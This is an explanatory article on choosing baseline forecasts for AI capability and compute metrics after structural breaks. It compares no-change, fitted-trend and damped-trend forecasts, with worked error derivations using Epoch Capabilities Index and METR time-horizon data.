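# Baseline forecasts for AI metrics after a structural break: no-change versus fitted trend

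## What is being forecast, and what a baseline is for

A baseline forecast is a simple, mechanical prediction, such as "next year's value will equal this year's" or "the past trend will continue". In AI, people mostly try to forecast measures of what models can do and of the computing power used to build them. Several of these measures grew so regularly for years that a straight line through the past seemed an adequate baseline. That line can mislead when a series jumps or begins to grow at a different speed, because it is fitted to data from a process that may have ended.

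OpenAI's release of its model o1 on 17 December 2024 is an example. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability. Among conventional language models, the best score had been rising by about 6 points a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The new model was one of the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its score of 142.7 was 8.4 points above the trend line for conventional models, which is more than a year's growth, and above the top of the line's 90% prediction interval, about 139.

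Suppose someone had to forecast the best score a year ahead. Leaving it where it was gives 142.7. Extending the old line gives 140.7, which cannot be right, since o1 had already beaten it and a record does not fall. Starting from o1's score and adding a year of the old growth gives 149.1. The record in December 2025 was in fact 155.1, set by GPT-5.2 Pro, so all three forecasts were too low, by very different amounts. (The exercise has some hindsight in it. Epoch AI had not yet built the index in 2024, and two of the ten models behind the line came out after o1.)

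### Four kinds of series

The most familiar AI metric is the score on a single benchmark, which is the percentage of a fixed set of test questions or tasks that a model gets right. The floor is 0% or the score from random guessing (25% on a four-option multiple-choice test), and the ceiling is at or near 100%. Epoch AI points out that the score separates models only in the middle of this range, since bad and terrible models both score 0% and good and superb models both score 100%. Models now cross the middle quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, though the 88% is for a second version of the test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 98% for that model, and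 a straight line through these scores soon passes 100%.

The ECI is an attempt to get round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the gap between capability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

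When C equals D, the model should get half the questions right. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as C increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement raises the ARC-AGI score more than twice as much as the WeirdML score, which is a fair reason not to judge the pace of AI progress by any single benchmark.

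Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone, without using release dates or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI sets the arbitrary unit by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on it. Claude Fable 5 has a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so the uncertainty about one model equals several months of recent growth.

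METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks, estimates the times for the rest, and runs the model on every task several times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, as described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. It also cautions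 there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Time horizons are best plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so 5 to 10 minutes takes up as much room as 5 to 10 hours. One reason is that steady doubling makes a straight line on this scale, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR instead fitted a straight line to the horizons in plain minutes, using data to March 2025, the fit was much worse.

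The other reason is that the error is roughly proportional to the horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an early version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9, and Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The newer model's interval is about a hundred times wider in minutes, but the top of each interval is 4.3 times the bottom. METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and concludes that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

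The ECI needs no such conversion, since it behaves much like a logarithm. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that their capability score rose roughly linearly with the log of the time horizon. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

Training compute, unlike the other three series, measures an input, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers often don't disclose this number, so outsiders estimate it. They may multiply the number of parameters by the amount of training data and by about six, or work from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth for frontier language models at a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or one doubling every 5.2 months. Over the whole period, that is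 a factor of about 10,000. On a linear scale, all but the last few models would sit near the bottom of the chart, but on a log scale the series is close to a straight line that rises 0.7 powers of ten a year.

For any of these measures, forecasters usually care about the frontier series, the best value that any model has reached up to each date. This series stays flat until a model sets a new record, then jumps. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June 2026 and no model had beaten it by mid-August, so a no-change forecast was exactly right over those two months. The fitted line kept rising and by mid-August was 2 points above the record.

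### A reference and a default

People ask a baseline to do two different jobs, and much confusion about which baseline is best comes from mixing them up.

One use of a baseline is as a reference for scoring other forecasts. If an expert's prediction was off by 5 points, nobody can tell whether that is good without knowing how far off a forecast made without expertise would have been. A reference has to be simple, the same for everyone, and hard to adjust after the fact, but it does not have to be accurate. The no-change forecast, which takes the latest value as the prediction, meets these requirements and has no parameters to estimate. A fitted trend requires choosing at least a starting date, and a forecaster who can choose the date can pick a reference that is easy to beat.

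The other use of a baseline is as a default belief to plan on when no better forecast is available, and there its accuracy is what matters. Ho and colleagues used a trend this way when they extended their capability score to October 2028. The resulting forecast, which they called naive, implied a time horizon of about 17 weeks.

A no-change forecast can be a good reference for judging other forecasts but a poor default for planning. For example, a team might have started designing a benchmark in September 2026, when the record was 162.5, and wanted the best model to score about 50% at the end of the year. If the team assumed no change, it would set the difficulty at 162.5. Epoch AI's trend line gives 169.9 for 31 December, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3, which excludes the no-change forecast. With a slope like ARC-AGI's, a model at 169.9 would score 83%, and the benchmark would have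 lost most of its usefulness by release. The no-change forecast can still serve as a yardstick, but when a series has risen for years, almost anyone who predicts a modest rise will beat it.

### Level shifts and slope changes

A structural break is a lasting change in the process or relationship that a forecasting model describes. The two simple kinds that matter most here are a level shift, in which the series jumps once and then grows at its old rate, and a slope change, in which the growth rate changes. Suppose an index stands at 112 in year 2 and has been growing by 6 points a year. A level shift might add 8 points once, on top of the usual growth, while a slope change might raise growth to 14 points a year.

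| Year | No break | Level shift of 8 | Slope change from 6 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 3 | 118 | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | 124 | 132 | 140 |
| 5 | 130 | 138 | 154 |

A level shift and a slope change both give a value of 126 in year 3, so a forecaster cannot tell from that number alone which has happened. After a level shift the old trend line stays wrong by 8 points, while after a slope change its error grows every year. By year 5 the two cases differ by 16 points.

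OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026, about seven times as fast.

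A real break can combine a jump in level with a change in slope. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models, with a slope of 14 points a year, and another to the conventional ones, with a slope of 6. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, so their arrival looks like both a jump and a faster climb. The date of the break is also uncertain. In another analysis of the same index, Epoch AI found a single acceleration of 90% and placed it in April 2024, before any reasoning model was out.

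### What "no change" can mean

"Assume no change" can mean that the level stays the same, so the record stays where it is, or that the growth rate stays the same, so the record keeps rising as before. In December 2024 the first reading gave 142.7 and the second gave 149.1. A person who said "I expect nothing unusual next year" could have meant either.

"No change" is also ambiguous for series that grow by ratios. Suppose the largest training run used 1 unit of compute last year and 5 units this year. The forecast for next year is 5 units if the level does not change, 9 if the yearly increase does not change, and 25 if the growth factor does not change. Below, "no-change forecast" without a qualifier means no change in level.

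### Measuring the error

The absolute error of a forecast is the size of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. One way to summarize the accuracy of several forecasts is to average their absolute errors. Another is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so RMSE suits a planner for whom one error of 10 points does more harm than two of 5.

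Skill compares a forecast's error with that of the reference:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that ties with no change has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than no change has a negative skill. For the o1 case, the table shows the skill, calculated from the RMSE, of the three forecasts of December 2024 after six months, when the record was 147.5, and after a year, when it was 155.1.

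| Forecast | Error, June 2025 | Error, December 2025 | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in level | 4.8 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Old line extended | 10.0 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 12.4 | −0.32 |
| Old growth from o1's score | 1.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.53 |

For the no-change forecast, the squared errors are about 23 and 154, which average about 89 and give a root-mean-square error of 9.4. The old trend line did worse than this assumption that progress had stopped. Its slope was too low, but most of its error came from starting 8.4 points below a score a model had already reached. Two outcomes from a single starting date can illustrate the comparison but not test it.

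A skill of 0.53 also makes the forecast sound more accurate than it was. The forecast was still wrong by 6 points after a year, nearly a full year of growth at the old rate. Its score was high because the reference forecast was so far off, and such scores become easier to reach the faster a series climbs.

For time horizons and compute, the errors should be measured in logarithms too. If a model turns out to have a horizon of 320 minutes, forecasts of 160 and 640 minutes were each wrong by one doubling. If the errors were measured in minutes, the higher forecast would have twice the error of the lower one, and over many forecasts that would reward guessing low.

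## Checking whether the measuring instrument changed

A score depends on the test as well as on the model, so a series can break because somebody changed the test. It makes sense to rule this out before asking what happened to the pace of progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public record up to August 2026, describes a score roughly like this:

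score = h(capability; version, protocol, budget, judge) + error

The function h is the benchmark, which converts a model's capability into a score. The protocol includes the prompt and the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. The budget is the amount of computation the model may use on its answers, and the judge is the person or program that marks them. A change in any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

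To tell how much of a jump in scores is progress, a forecaster needs models that were scored both before and after the benchmark changed. Suppose a benchmark's publisher doubles the budget models are allowed, and a new model then raises the record from 60% to 70%. If the previous record holder gets 68% with the new budget, the larger budget accounts for 8 of the 10 points and the new model for only 2.

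### Two versions of the time horizon

METR did this kind of re-measurement in January 2026, when it replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon with version 1.1. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more went from 14 to 31 (METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest). It then measured 14 models again. These are some of the results, in minutes:

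| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated horizons of the oldest models fell and those of newer models rose, which makes the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9. METR attributes most of the change in the horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

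The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both versions. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both trend lines use the same old values for those models.

Mixing the versions can create a false break. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out about three and a half months apart. Taking GPT-5's horizon from version 1.0 and Opus 4.5's from version 1.1 gives a rise from 138 minutes to 320, or 1.2 doublings, which is well above either version's trend. Within version 1.1, the rise is from 214 minutes to 320, or 0.6 doublings, which is a little below trend.

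METR also switched from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. With Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, while the other three moved by less than 20%. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, so a scaffold can favor particular models. On the new tasks, the three models METR ran with both programs got nearly the same horizons, and METR concludes that the software explains a fairly small share of the revisions. Computation budgets need the same kind of test, since Costa cites evidence that scores at one fixed budget can understate what some systems can do and even change their order.

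### Converting old scores to a new scale

Measuring old models again is expensive, and sometimes impossible because the developer has withdrawn them. The alternative is to convert their old scores. Costa uses a simple linking equation:

g(new score) = α + β · g(old score) + error

Here g is a transformation, such as the logarithm. If β equals 1, the versions differ only by the constant α, so switching versions looks like a level shift. If β is above 1, the new version stretches the scale, so the switch looks like a slope change.

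For seven models with horizons in both METR versions, Costa estimated β at 1.206 on a log scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling in version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings in version 1.1. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR measured. The change from version 1.0 to 1.1 therefore accounts for most of the apparent speed-up.

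But the estimate comes from only seven models, and it ranged from 1.13 to 1.28 when Costa left out one model at a time. A sample like this has an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if the slope differs from 1 by about 25%. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference equally well would take about 31 shared models, more than twice as many as METR measured again. At the version 1.1 growth rate, missing a 10% difference would put a forecast off by only about 20% after one year, but by a factor of 1.8 after three.

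More shared models would help most if they were spread over the whole range of scores. A second measuring program to compare with METR's would also help, because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit come from METR.

### Running out of hard tasks

Another problem by early 2026 was that the best models could do most of METR's suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model rarely fails, there is little data on where its success rate drops to half, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve METR assumes.

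METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment in which the analyst changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one. This happened because METR's curve has a slope as well as a midpoint. A few failures on easy tasks had made the curve fall gently, and removing them made it steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

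METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A forecaster who compared a new model's corrected value with an old model's uncorrected one would have seen a slowdown that did not happen.

The choice of tasks made an even larger difference, and a handful of tasks determine whether the release of Opus 4.6 looks like a break. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons stayed within 5–10% of their usual values. Opus 4.5, its predecessor, was released two and a half months earlier and had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 therefore gained about one and a quarter doublings on all the tasks, twice what the trend predicted, but only about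 half a doubling on the private tasks, which is roughly the trend. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at the optimization problems among them.

METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, was partly a response to this shortage. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

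The new doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. Progress therefore seems to have sped up or slowed down depending on which estimate is used. A comparison can show a change of pace only if it covers the same dates and the same models on both suites.

### Growth rates are firmer than levels

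METR treats the human completion time for each task as exact, though it often rests on a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

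The reason is simple arithmetic. If every horizon H is too high by the same factor k, then

log(kH) = log k + log H

If every human time is multiplied by the same factor k, the whole line moves up by log k and its slope stays the same. The change from version 1.0 to version 1.1 altered the slope because METR changed the tasks and the errors were not the same for every model. ErnestScribbler kept the tasks and varied only the human times. This analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they would for a typical engineer, and the true doubling time could be different.

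An error in the latest measurement matters a great deal for a no-change forecast, because the forecast is simply that measurement carried forward. Suppose METR measures a horizon of 40 hours when the true figure is 20. The no-change forecast for next year is then 40 hours. If METR measures next year's models with the same tasks and the same bias, the bias affects both the forecast and the result, so it cancels out. It does not cancel out if METR replaces the tasks in the meantime, or if a manager uses the forecast to decide which jobs to hand over to an AI.

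Random error is a separate problem. A no-change forecast uses a single noisy measurement, while a line fitted to ten models averages out some of the noise. The record is also the highest of many noisy estimates, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

Any constant bias in the level also affects a fitted trend, but there it amounts to a delay. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest rate. A forecast of when models will reach some horizon would be off by about that much, which is tolerable if the date is years away. The no-change forecast assumes no growth, so it gives no date to correct.

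However, the doubling time is robust only for tasks like METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as horizons based on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the METR-style figures from ECI scores, and METR found that reasonable changes of method can double a recent model's 80% horizon. But an error of that size is far too small to explain a 33-fold gap. Forecasters of AI's usefulness at work should not assume that METR's level or growth rate carries over.

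An apparent acceleration may also reflect how task difficulty varies with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and compares this with how long the tasks take people. Longer tasks are generally harder, but difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a steady rate, their measured time horizons would grow quickly through this range and then more slowly. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in this range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

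Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so claims about how fast AI is improving have no firm basis. This is a strong objection to claims about capability in general, but a weaker one to forecasts of what METR or Epoch AI will publish next year, because the published number is itself what is being forecast.

### Scores near 100%

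Ordinary benchmark scores have an uneven scale too, because of their floor and ceiling. Suppose the best score on a test was 88% last year and is 95% now. A straight line gives 102% for next year, which is impossible. The usual remedy is to fit the trend to the logit of the score, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 88% is 1.99 and the logit of 95% is 2.94, so the series rose by 0.95. Another rise of 0.95 gives 3.90, or a score of 98.0%. The forecast for the year after that is 99.2%, and later forecasts can keep rising without reaching 100%.

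The logit also fits the ECI's S-shaped formula. With capability C, difficulty D and slope α as before, taking the logit of both sides gives a straight line:

logit(expected score) = α(C − D)

If capability rises steadily, the logit of the score does too, but the percentage does not. With a rise of one logit a year, a score would go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, with yearly gains of 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Someone looking at the percentages might report an acceleration and later a slowdown, although the models' rate of progress never changed. A real acceleration would hardly show in the percentages once scores were near 100%.

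The no-change forecast does well near the ceiling because the test has little room left to register progress. In the example above, if the best score next year is 98%, a flat forecast of 95% is off by 3 points, and it can never be off by more than 5. Starting from 50%, the same improvement in logits would raise the score to 72%, and the flat forecast would be off by 22 points. If a forecaster averages errors in percentage points across many benchmarks, the ones near their ceiling will bias the result toward the no-change forecast.

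The transformation also affects how test versions are linked. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentages the slope β was 1.31, which suggests that the new test stretches the scale. In logits it was 0.98 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.16), which suggests a simple shift, although six models are too few to confirm this. The example shows that the choice of scale can create or remove a change of slope.

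Logits are infinite at 0% and 100%, and they magnify small differences near those ends. On a test with 100 questions, one more right answer moves the logit by 0.04 at 50% and by 0.23 at 95%. The real ceiling may also be below 100%, because the answer key is wrong for some questions. If it is wrong for 3% of them, a perfect model scores 97%, and the 98% forecast above is impossible. Dividing the score by the real ceiling before taking the logit corrects for this, if the ceiling is roughly known. Multiple-choice tests need a similar correction at the low end for guessing.

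### When an index revises its own past

The ECI has no ceiling, but its scores for old models can change even if nobody tests them again, because Epoch AI estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. Results from a new model may raise the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which in turn raises the score of every model that did well on it.

The choice of units can spread a revision further. The distance between the two fixed scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, determines the size of a point. If c is a model's capability before this conversion, then

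ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (c of GPT-5 − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Suppose the estimates of c are 2.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.0 for GPT-5 and 5.0 for the newest model, which then has an ECI of 160. If new data raise GPT-5's estimate to 4.2 without changing the other two, the newest model's ECI falls to 157.3. The 2.7-point drop equals more than two months of growth at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The growth rate measured over models other than GPT-5 would also fall by 9%, and someone comparing an old chart with a new one might mistake this for a slowdown.

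A new estimation method can have similar effects, so Epoch AI's move to a Bayesian version of the ECI in November 2026 calls for the same care. Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, an assumption made before seeing the scores about which values are plausible. The prior generally has the most influence where data are scarce, which in a capability index usually means the newest models. Those models' scores set the level of a no-change forecast and the end of a fitted line.

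An index with more programming and mathematics benchmarks could also show a sharper break than one with fewer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the three measures on which it found a real acceleration lean heavily on these subjects, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models more easily.

In practice, an ECI forecaster should take the starting value and the outcome from the same edition of the index. If Epoch AI has revised the scores since the forecast, the forecaster can recalculate both the no-change forecast and the trend from the new edition, using only the models that were out at the forecast origin. This puts all the numbers on one scale but also brings in some information from after that date, which is a problem in backtests too. Saving a copy of the data on the day of the forecast is therefore useful.

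## The candidate baselines and the error each makes after a break

Once a series is on one consistent scale, a forecaster can extend it with several simple baselines, and their forecasts can be far apart after a break. They differ in where they start (at the latest value or on a fitted line) and how fast they rise from there.

For a forecast h years ahead, let y be the latest value, b the yearly growth before the break, and L the value of the old trend line on the forecast date. For time horizons and training compute, y, b and L are in logarithms.

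| Baseline | Forecast for h years ahead | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | y | Growth stops |
| Random walk with drift | y + h × (y − value m years ago) / m | Growth matches its average over the last m years |
| Trend fitted to all data | Least-squares line through the whole series | One line describes the past and the future |
| Old line extended | L + bh | No lasting break has happened |
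| Old slope from the latest value | y + bh | The break was only a jump |
| Post-break trend | Least-squares line through the data since the break | Growth since the break will last |
| Damped trend | y + r × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) | Growth will fade |

The random walk with drift depends on only the first and last data points. Nau explains in *Notes on the random walk model* that the drift is the slope of the line between them, not a regression slope, and that it is very sensitive to how much history the forecaster includes. The post-break trend also requires a choice of starting date, because the forecaster has to decide when the break happened.

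The damped trend comes from Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. Here r is the latest estimate of growth per period, h counts periods, and φ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks the growth a little more in each period. If φ is 0, the forecast is flat, and if φ is 1, it is a straight line. In between, the forecast levels off after adding a total of φ/(1 − φ) periods of growth. With quarterly data and φ = 0.9, that is nine quarters' worth, however far ahead the forecast goes. (Gardner and McKenzie start from a weighted average of recent values. Starting from the latest value makes the comparison simpler.)

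### Deriving the errors

Suppose that s years before the forecast, the series jumped by d and its yearly growth changed from b to b + g. By the forecast date it has moved away from the old line by the jump plus s years of extra growth:

y = L + d + gs

If the new growth rate continues, then h years later the series will reach

outcome = y + (b + g)h

Subtracting each forecast from this outcome gives its error, which is positive if the forecast was too low.

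| Baseline | Error without noise |
|---|---|
| No change | (b + g)h |
| Old line extended | d + g(s + h) |
| Old slope from the latest value | gh |
| Random walk with drift, m greater than s | [g(m − s) − d] × h/m |
| Post-break trend | 0 |
| Damped trend | (b + g)h − r(φ + φ² + … + φʰ) |

A no-change forecast misses all growth after the latest value, including the part that continues the old trend. The size of the jump does not affect its error, because the latest value already includes the jump. Extending the old slope from the latest value leaves only the change in growth, g, as a source of error.

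The series rises by bm + d + gs over the window, and dividing by m gives a drift of b + (d + gs)/m. If growth has sped up, this drift is too low because part of the window comes from the slower period. If the series has only jumped, it is too high because the formula spreads the jump over m years as if it were regular growth. A window that starts after the break avoids both errors.

A line fitted to all the data takes more work. Least squares is linear, so one can fit the old line and the departures from it separately and add the results. The departures are zero before the break, and after it they are d plus g for every year since. Suppose the data are evenly spread over m years and a fraction p = s/m of them come after the break. The jump then adds 6dp(1 − p)/m to the fitted slope, and the change in growth adds gp²(3 − 2p). Working out the height of the line as well gives

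error = d(1 − p)(1 − 3p − 6ph/m) + g(1 − p)²[s + (1 + 2p)h]

After an upward jump, this line is too low at first, but once more than a third of the data come after the jump, it is too high at every horizon. After a rise in the growth rate, it is always too low. That error grows at first, because the few new data points raise the line more slowly than the series rises, and shrinks once there are enough of them.

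The ranking of the baselines therefore depends on d, g, s and h. In *Forecasting with Breaks*, Clements and Hendry (2006) likewise conclude that, for economic models, the consequences of a break depend on the type of break and the form of the model.

One comparison has a simple answer. After an upward break, no change beats the old line if

h < (d + gs)/b

The right-hand side is the time the old line takes to reach the latest value. Until then, the line predicts values below the current record, which are impossible in a frontier series. The no-change forecast beats the old line only at these horizons. A forecaster who replaced the impossible values with the current record would, without noise, never do worse than the no-change forecast.

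### Growth rises from 8 to 15 points a year

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. These rates are for the best score of any model, so they differ from the separate rates for conventional models (6 points a year) and reasoning models (14 points a year).

Consider a forecast made in April 2025, one year after the break, so that b = 8, g = 7, s = 1 and d = 0. The no-change forecast is too low by 15h. The old line is already 7 points too low and falls another 7 behind each year, for an error of 7(1 + h). The errors are equal when

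15h = 7(1 + h)

which gives h = 7/8 of a year, or 10.5 months. No change wins at shorter horizons and the old line at longer ones. The old slope restarted from the latest value is off by 7h and beats both of them at every horizon.

The 10.5 months depends on an uncertain estimate of the old growth rate. Epoch AI extended its data back to December 2021 but advises caution with estimates from before 2023. If the old rate was 6 points a year, the no-change forecast would beat the old line for 18 months. If it was 10 points a year, the no-change forecast would beat it for only 6 months. The restarted slope would still beat both forecasts.

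### A jump of 6 points with steady growth

Now suppose growth was 14 points a year all along and the series jumped up once by 6 points. The old line is 6 points too low at every horizon. The no-change forecast is too low by 14h points at a horizon of h years, so its error passes 6 points after about 5 months and is more than twice the old line's after a year. A forecast that extends the old slope from the latest value is exactly right.

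The table shows the errors of all seven baselines in both examples, assuming three years of evenly spread data and a break one year before the forecast. The damped trend starts from the true new growth rate, with φ = 0.9 per quarter.

| Baseline | Faster growth, 1 year ahead | Faster growth, 2 years ahead | Jump only, 1 year ahead | Jump only, 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 |
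| Random walk with drift | 4.7 | 9.3 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Trend fitted to all data | 8.3 | 13.5 | −2.7 | −5.3 |
| Old line extended | 14.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Old slope from the latest value | 7.0 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-break trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damped trend | 3.4 | 10.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |

The no-change forecast has the largest error in every column. The random walk with drift is never exactly right, but it does fairly well in both cases, which is useful to a forecaster who cannot tell which kind of break has happened. The post-break trend is perfect only because the example has no noise.

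### Adding noise to the scores

Suppose each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what the ECI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 implies. The expected squared error of a forecast is then the square of its error without noise plus the variance that the noise adds.

In a no-change forecast, noise enters through both the latest score and the outcome, so the added variance is 2² + 2² = 8. One year ahead, in the example with faster growth, the RMSE rises from 15 to √(225 + 8) = 15.3, which is hardly a difference. For the old slope from the latest value it rises from 7 to √(49 + 8) = 7.5, if the old slope is known exactly. (Restarting a trend from one noisy score has a cost too, so it pays only if the break is large compared with the noise.)

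The post-break trend suffers much more, because it has to estimate a slope from a few scores that are close together in time. For n scores with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is

σ² × [1 + 1/n + (h + average age of the scores)² / S]

where S is the sum of the squared distances, in years, between the scores' dates and their average date. When the scores cover only a short period, S is tiny and the error is very large. The table shows the result for forecasts one year ahead, with evenly spaced scores.

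| Time since the break | Scores since the break | RMSE of the post-break trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 12.9 |
| 6 months | 3 | 7.4 |
| 1 year | 5 | 4.4 |

If growth has nearly doubled, the post-break trend does little better than no change three months after the break, and much worse than the old slope. It is about as accurate as the old slope at six months and clearly better after a year. If the series has only jumped, the old slope has an RMSE of 2.8 and is still more accurate than the post-break trend after a year.

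### Shocks that last

A measurement error is gone at the next measurement, but other shocks last. If a laboratory finds a better training method, later models keep the benefit. The choice between a fitted line and a random walk with drift is partly a judgment about which kind of shock is more common. A regression line treats every departure from it as temporary:

value at time t = starting value + bt + error

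In a random walk with drift, each value builds on the one before, so every shock stays in the series:

value at time t = previous value + b + shock

Every year of a random walk therefore brings a small level shift, and it makes sense to start the forecast from the latest value.

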